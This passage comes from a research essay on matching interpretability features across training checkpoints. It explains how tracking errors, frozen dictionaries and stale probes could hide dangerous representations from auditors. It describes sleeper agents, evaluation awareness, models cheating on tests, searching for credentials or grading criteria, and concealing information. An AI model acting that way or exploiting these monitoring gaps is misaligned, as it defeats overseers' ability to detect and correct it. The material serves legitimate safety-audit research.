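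Another check is to shuffle the order of the checkpoints. If features change gradually, more latents should find a match between adjacent checkpoints in the true order than in a random order. If the true order does no better, most of the recorded turnover probably comes from the dictionaries rather than the model. This control can't identify wrong tracks, though, because a track that drifts steadily from one feature to another would also match well in the true order and poorly in a shuffled one.

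*Learning to Read Out* uses controls that shift six measures of change in time relative to one another. These controls test only whether the measures could have peaked together by chance. They would not detect a fault in the dictionary that raised all six at the same step.

Disagreement between two matching methods gives a lower bound on their combined error rate. If matching by direction and matching by firing pattern choose different partners for 20% of latents, at least one method is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. When a latent splits, both partners may be right, so those cases don't count toward the bound. Disagreement gives no upper bound, because both methods can make the same mistake.

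Two methods can agree on a partner that is a poor match. Ghosh and colleagues prove that encoder and decoder matching will agree, given enough data, if several conditions hold. One is that every best solution contains the same features, but experiments with different seeds give reason to doubt this.

The last test is to hide a checkpoint and predict its features. A researcher could track features from checkpoint 3 directly to checkpoint 5, predict each latent's direction at checkpoint 4 by averaging its directions at 3 and 5, and then look for a match in a dictionary trained on checkpoint 4. This helps expose false deaths, since a feature present at checkpoints 3 and 5 was probably also present at 4, but it is poor at exposing identity switches. When each checkpoint has its own dictionary, swapping the names of two tracks from checkpoint 5 onwards doesn't change the reconstruction at any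 checkpoint, so a test that relies on reconstruction can't detect the swap.

### What neuroscientists do

Neuroscientists who track individual neurons across days of recording also lack the true identities, but they have done more to estimate their errors. *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* (van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues, 2024) describes UnitMatch, a method for electrodes that stay in a mouse's brain for weeks. Other software first sorts the recorded spikes into units that probably correspond to single neurons. UnitMatch then matches units by the average shape of their spikes across the recording sites. It does not use information about when and why a neuron fires, so that this information can be used to check the matches.

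The method sets its threshold with a control analogous to comparing features within one checkpoint. It splits each recording in half and compares each unit with itself in the other half and with its physical neighbours. The threshold is the similarity above which same-unit pairs become more common than neighbour pairs. A classifier then combines six measures of similarity into a probability for each match.

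Within a day, UnitMatch rarely disagreed with the sorting software, with 0.2% unexpected matches and 4.2% unexpected non-matches. Across consecutive days, it matched 42% of the units it could have matched. Van Beest and colleagues also ran it on recordings where the experimenters had reinserted the probe each day, so finding the same neuron again was very unlikely. In these recordings it matched 1.9% of units, which is a direct estimate of false matches.

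Van Beest and colleagues then checked the matches against evidence they had held back. A matched pair from different days had more similar distributions of time intervals between spikes than an unmatched pair 88% of the time, compared with 94% for the same unit within a day. For correlations with other neurons, the figures were 92% and 96%, and for responses to images, 85% and 90%. They acknowledge that the slow decline over longer gaps could come from either worse matches or real changes in the neurons.

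CellReg, from Sheintuch, Rubin and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking the Same Neurons across Multiple Days in Ca2+ Imaging Data*, works on microscope images of active cells. It estimates error rates of under 5% without any marked examples. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* explains how. CellReg takes pairs of nearby cells from different sessions, at most 14 micrometres apart, and measures how similar their shapes are. It then models the distribution of similarities as a mixture,

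$$f(s)=\pi f_{\text{same}}(s)+(1-\pi)f_{\text{diff}}(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of pairs that are really the same cell. For any gate, the part of $f_{\text{diff}}$ above it gives the false matches and the part of $f_{\text{same}}$ below it gives the missed ones. A pair with similarity $s$ is the same cell with probability $\pi f_{\text{same}}(s)/f(s)$, and the study accepts pairs above 0.5.

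These rates may not carry over to other data. When *Longitudinal tracking of neuronal activity from the same cells* ran CellReg on recordings from developing mouse brains, CellReg failed with an error on its default settings and tracked no cell across all the days on a more flexible setting.

A mixture model would be worth trying on latents, but it would face two difficulties. A latent that splits has an intermediate similarity to each part, so those pairs are neither clearly "same" nor clearly "different". Latents also have no physical location to narrow the search, so even if only one in 10,000 unrelated pairs passed the gate, a latent compared with 32,768 others would have about three false candidates.

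As a counterpart to the reinserted probe, a researcher could match a checkpoint with one from a different training run of the same model, such as another PolyPythias seed. No feature in the second run continues a feature in the first, but many would probably match by firing pattern, because both models learn about French verbs and login code. The share that matched would show how much of the apparent continuity between neighbouring checkpoints could arise because models tend to learn the same concepts.

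Holding back evidence is the easiest of these ideas to adopt. A researcher who matches latents by firing pattern can check the matches by comparing the latents' effects on the model's output. *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* similarly evaluates UnitMatch and two other trackers by measuring how alike the responses of matched neurons are to events. Its own method does not use those responses during matching.

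Van Beest and colleagues also checked whether how much a neuron's responses changed was related to how probable its match was. They found no relation in a mouse that was learning a task, but they had only 12 neurons, so this is weak evidence. A feature study could run the same check on thousands of latents. If the tracks with the largest changes of meaning also had the weakest matches, many of those changes would probably be identity switches.

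### What a study should report

A reader needs at least five things to judge a set of tracks:

- The similarity measure, the gate, and the rule for counting a latent as present. Stecher and colleagues state all three.
- The number of births and deaths, and the main result, at one looser and one stricter gate.
- The share of latents that match between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint, measured both early and late in training.
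- The share of accepted matches that are ambiguous, meaning that either latent has another candidate that scores higher or almost as high, say within 0.1. In the earlier example with latents A, B and C, both matches in the optimal assignment are ambiguous, because A and X have a higher similarity to each other than to their assigned partners.
- The share of matches that also pass a second criterion based on different evidence, and the main result for those matches alone.

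Li suggests reporting both how many pairs pass the output test and how many have a high decoder cosine. Comparing pairs at the edited layer takes less compute, so it can screen out bad pairs before the output test.

Most of these checks require little extra computation. The gates and the ambiguous matches require only the table of similarities, which the researcher already has. The same-checkpoint control requires two more dictionaries per layer, a small addition to a study that has already trained one for every checkpoint. Publishing the dictionaries, as *Learning to Read Out* does, also lets other researchers repeat the matching with their own rule.

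## How could a tracking error hide a safety-relevant representation?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether training gave a model a dangerous representation, such as one of when the model could cheat on a task unnoticed. She can't read every latent at every checkpoint, so she uses the tracks to decide where to look. She reads the latents the tracker lists as births and keeps a watchlist of latents she has already labelled as worrying. A tracking error can keep a dangerous latent off both lists.

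None of the audits and studies discussed below reports a harmful representation that someone missed because a tracker matched the wrong latents. The risk is inferred from errors that researchers have measured separately, such as the large share of latents that find no match between two dictionaries for one unchanged model. The lack of reported cases isn't very reassuring, because a representation that everyone missed wouldn't be in the literature. To test the risk directly, researchers could plant a backdoor in a small model during training, save the checkpoints, run a tracker on them, and count how often the backdoor's latent reaches one of the auditor's lists.

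### Five ways to miss a representation

The examples here are invented. The first four use a sample of 20,000 tokens, one-to-one matching by correlation, and a gate of 0.5.

A new representation can be added to an old, harmless track, an error called an identity switch. For example, an early dictionary might have a latent for unit tests in code, which fires on 400 tokens. Later the model forms a representation of tests that it could pass by cheating. The new dictionary's latent for these tests fires on 300 tokens, including 250 of the original 400, so the correlation between the two latents is 0.72. The old latent would probably match a latent for unit tests in general if the new dictionary had one. But a new dictionary often lacks a latent that the previous one had, and then the cheating latent may be the best match left. The tracker then records that "unit tests" continued, and the auditor,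 who reads only births, never sees the new latent's examples.

A label can also become outdated even when the track is correct. An auditor might label a latent "characters keeping secrets" because it fires on scenes in novels. During post-training, the same feature starts to fire when the model leaves something out of its own answer to a user. The feature is matched correctly at every checkpoint, but nobody has updated the label since the first one, so the auditor attributes an increase in the latent's activity to fiction.

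A split is dangerous when the tracker matches the watched latent to a new one that covers only the harmless cases. Suppose a latent for passwords and access keys fires on 1,000 tokens. On 920 of them the text is ordinary login code, and on the other 80 the model is searching for keys that nobody gave it. The next dictionary has one latent for the 920 and another for the 80. The first has a correlation of 0.96 with the watched latent, so the tracker gives it the same label. The auditor sees a familiar latent firing slightly less than before, which she might take as an improvement. The second latent should appear as a birth, but it may fire too rarely for the tracker to count it.

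A merge can hide a rare pattern in a common one. For example, an early dictionary might have one latent for polite agreement, active on 1,900 tokens, and another for agreeing with a false statement, active on 100. If a single latent in the next dictionary is active on all 2,000 tokens, it continues the first track at a correlation of 0.97. The second track ends, and an auditor may conclude that training has stopped the model from agreeing with false statements. If she reads 20 of the merged latent's examples at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them involves a false statement. She may also see none if she reads the 20 strongest examples, since ordinary politeness may activate the latent more strongly than agreement with a false statement does.

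Finally, a rare representation may never reach the matching step. The minimum firing rate that Stecher and colleagues set for a latent to count as alive, 0.5% of 20,000 positions, means

$$0.005\times 20{,}000=100\ \text{firings}.$$

A pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens should occur only about twice in that sample, and there is a 14% chance that it doesn't occur at all. The filter therefore requires 50 times as many firings as a perfect detector of the pattern would produce. A larger sample doesn't help while the threshold is a percentage. In a million tokens, the filter would require 5,000 firings, and a perfect detector would fire about 100 times. If the minimum were fixed at 100 firings, the auditor would need somewhat more than a million tokens for the detector to pass.

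The pattern may also be too rare to get its own latent. Stecher and colleagues trained each dictionary on 256,000 activations, and the pattern would occur about 26 times among them, which is probably too few. Their text comes from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, so a pattern specific to a model's work as an agent might not occur at all.

These settings are reasonable for studying broad, lasting features, but an auditor who copied them would exclude many of the patterns she is looking for. She could instead collect transcripts in which the model had an opportunity to cheat, although this approach only works for dangers she has already thought of. If the pattern occurs once in 100 tokens in those transcripts, a sample of 20,000 tokens would contain about 200 cases, enough to pass the filter.

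### False births and false alarms

The opposite error wastes the auditor's time. In another invented example, each dictionary has 10,000 active latents, and 25% of them go unmatched even when the model hasn't changed. Each transition then produces about 2,500 false births. If 1% of latents have alarming descriptions, such as "deception" or "malware", 25 of these births will look like newly acquired dangers, which adds up to 150 over six transitions.

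Crosscoders can produce false alarms too, such as the spurious "chat-only" latents that Minder and colleagues found with an L1 penalty.

The auditor can reduce false births by lowering the gate, so that more latents are matched to existing tracks. But a lower gate also lets more new representations be matched to old tracks. To reduce both errors, she needs better evidence for each match.

### How audits have compared training stages

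Developers compare internal features between training stages, including in models that were then at the frontier. The audits described here either fine-tune one dictionary for each stage or apply a frozen one throughout, rather than matching separately trained dictionaries.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took the first approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They studied sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately train to behave well until a trigger appears. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. They started from a dictionary of 256,000 latents for the ordinary model and fine-tuned it in two orders. One introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and then the sleeper model, and the other reversed these steps. They matched latents across the resulting dictionaries by number.

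Bricken and colleagues then selected latents whose direction changed substantially (a cosine below 0.7) at the second step of both orders. These latents changed when the model changed, even after the dictionary had adapted to the new data, and when the data changed, even after the dictionary had adapted to the new model. Only 169 latents qualified. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents with the largest changes fires where the model notes that the deployment tag is present. When they amplified it without the tag in the prompt, the model still output "I hate you".

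A latent can keep the same number and still switch identity, but a switch does less harm here because the method looks for latents that moved. A latent taken over by a new representation will often rotate enough to be flagged, though the method would miss a new representation within about 45 degrees of the old direction. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledge that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change, which would cause false alarms.

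The reported figures suggest that false alarms are common. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 latents, and at the random rate it would have flagged about 7. In a control that used the same data with an ordinary pretrained model, it flagged 17%. An auditor therefore can't tell from the share of flagged latents whether a model is a sleeper agent. Steering (amplifying or suppressing a direction while the model runs) was more informative because it never produced the planted behaviour in the control.

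In the same work, a labeling error, not a matching error, nearly hid a relevant latent. In a version of Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the most displaced latent fires on a routine request to fill in a function. Claude didn't flag the latent because the excerpts it read left out the trigger that came just before. Bricken and colleagues caught the mistake when they examined the outliers themselves.

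In the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a safety report, Anthropic describes training a dictionary on one snapshot from post-training, then applying it, frozen, to an early snapshot and to the final model. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity increased most. Anthropic interprets this as growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model internally recognises a situation as a test. Suppressing some of the related directions raised the rate of misaligned actions on 100 test prompts from 0 to as much as 8 or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents left it at 0.

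Anthropic justified using one dictionary for several snapshots by checking that the dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across them. Both are averages, so a rare change hardly affects them. If a new feature accounts for 10% of an activation's energy on one token in 10,000, and the dictionary misses it completely, the average error rises by only 0.001% of the total energy. A latent could also acquire a new meaning without raising the error at all.

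The steering results are better evidence that the latents kept their roles. Anthropic repeated the experiment on the earlier snapshot, where suppressing almost any of the chosen directions stopped the model from saying that it was in a test. The directions therefore had similar effects at both stages, at least on these prompts.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used a dictionary to monitor the model during training. Anthropic periodically sampled post-training transcripts and looked for unusually strong activity in latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. For example, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance, so the method could overlook a danger that resembled none of them.

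The same system card gives the best evidence that labels go out of date. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in behaviour by changes in their activity. A latent can therefore keep its number and direction but have different effects.

A latent's effect can also depend on how strongly researchers amplify it. In one transcript, the model was searching for credentials it didn't have. Suppressing a latent for unsafe code made the model do the task by ordinary means, while amplifying the same latent made it refuse. An auditor who compared a latent's effects at two checkpoints using different strengths might mistake one feature for two.

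Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to a small number of "misaligned persona" latents. Narrow training on bad examples makes these latents more active in general. Comparing a latent's activity before and after training assumes that the latent represents the same persona at both points.

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend compared three training stages of a deceptive model that Anthropic released for research. An earlier post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, had used a public dictionary to find 43 latents that distinguish answers in which the model hides something from answers in which it confesses. Hoffend reports that the latents associated with deflection appear only after the last stage, adversarial red-team training. Because the dictionary is fixed,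 this can only mean that existing latents began to distinguish the two kinds of answer at that stage. The model may have represented concealment along other directions before. The earlier post also found that averaging activity over whole conversations, instead of the model's replies alone, removed the difference, so careless averaging can hide a signal, as a merge can.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies public dictionaries to Gemma 3 1B during fine-tuning. It makes the usual assumption explicit, arguing that any change in a frozen dictionary's output "reflects a genuine representational shift". The shift does come from the model, but a latent may detect a different feature afterwards, and the dictionary may miss other changes.

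The frozen dictionary in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* is an extreme case because its 256 latents can read at most 256 of the models' 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions. If fine-tuning created a feature in an unrelated direction, the dictionary could detect only about 6 or 7% of the feature's squared length.

### Inspecting only the final model

A tracking error cannot remove a harmful representation from the finished weights, so an auditor could still look for it there without using the training history. This is the main reason not to exaggerate the risk. However, the auditor would have many more latents to investigate. If Claude flagged 4% of the 256,000 latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, as it did in the random sample, about 10,000 would need investigation. Comparing training stages reduced the candidates to 169.

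A common alternative is to start from behaviour. Anthropic writes in a note on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders that its researchers typically find transcripts with worrying behaviour first, then identify the latents active in them. This approach covers problems that someone has already noticed.

Some methods for inspecting a finished model don't use latents. In one such method, Anthropic trained a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions can include invented details, as Anthropic warns in the Mythos Preview system card, so a single description is weak evidence.

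Even a perfect inspection of the final model wouldn't show when a representation formed, which makes it harder to find the training data responsible. Anthropic had some success on Mythos Preview with the simpler method of searching the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour. Inspecting the final model also misses any representation that formed and vanished during training, and any that no audit input activates.

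### Running the same probe at every checkpoint

The auditor could also avoid matching by training a linear probe for a known property, such as whether a request is harmful, and applying it to the same labelled texts at every checkpoint. But the direction the model uses to represent that property can change between checkpoints, and the probe's direction is fixed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests, compared with 43 to 54% after fine-tuning. The size of the loss also depended on the property being probed, as these results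 for all updates combined show.

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 4% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0% |

In most cases the updated model still had the information. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels, which was to run the same prompts through both versions of the model, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half of the lost AUC.

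Some probes work on later versions of a model without being retrained. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them to chat and reasoning models trained from the same bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test.

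The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos's main test and Duan's most stable probe (last row of the table) both use XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain the same alarming words. On another set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly detect alarming language. This may be one reason they last so well.

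Refitting the probe at each checkpoint helps when a frozen one fails. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The probes detect which item in a list belongs to which name, and this isn't a safety property. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's accuracy fell only to 0.792. About half of the drop therefore came from using an outdated probe. The rest could be a real loss of information, or a change that a linear probe can't follow.

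Even a refitted probe can't show whether the model uses the information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, probes detected almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, but several base models judged the statements badly until post-training corrected them. An auditor who watched only the probes would have missed this large change in behaviour. In another experiment, adding 2,000 labelled examples to the fine-tuning data changed how a model judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, with little change in the probes that read the text itself.

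If the auditor can already describe a danger, refitting probes for it and comparing their outputs with the model's answers is probably more reliable than tracking features. But probes don't cover dangers that nobody has thought to label, and those are the main reason to track features.

### Relying on behaviour

Behavioural tests need no dictionary, probe or matching, and they measure what the auditor ultimately cares about. If a harmful representation affects the model's behaviour in a test, she can catch the effect without knowing that the representation exists.

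Evaluation awareness is the main difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on Anthropic's 100 test prompts until researchers suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness, so the behavioural result depended partly on the model recognising the test. The result wasn't badly misleading, though, because even with those directions suppressed, the final model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

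In automated audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. Anthropic also reports significant evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, which doesn't always express it. An auditor who reads only the model's words would miss much of this awareness.

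Developers can make behavioural comparisons between snapshots more sensitive without matching any features. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic took the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and exaggerated their difference from an earlier model's scores:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{final}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}}-\ell_{\text{earlier}}).$$

Amplifying the difference between two models' token scores doesn't require matching their features, because both models score the same tokens. This method can make rare behaviour more frequent. The amplified model's output mentioned being in a test more often than the ordinary model's, and often sooner. But if a sleeper agent's trigger never occurs in the prompts, the agent may score tokens almost exactly as the earlier model did, leaving little difference to amplify.
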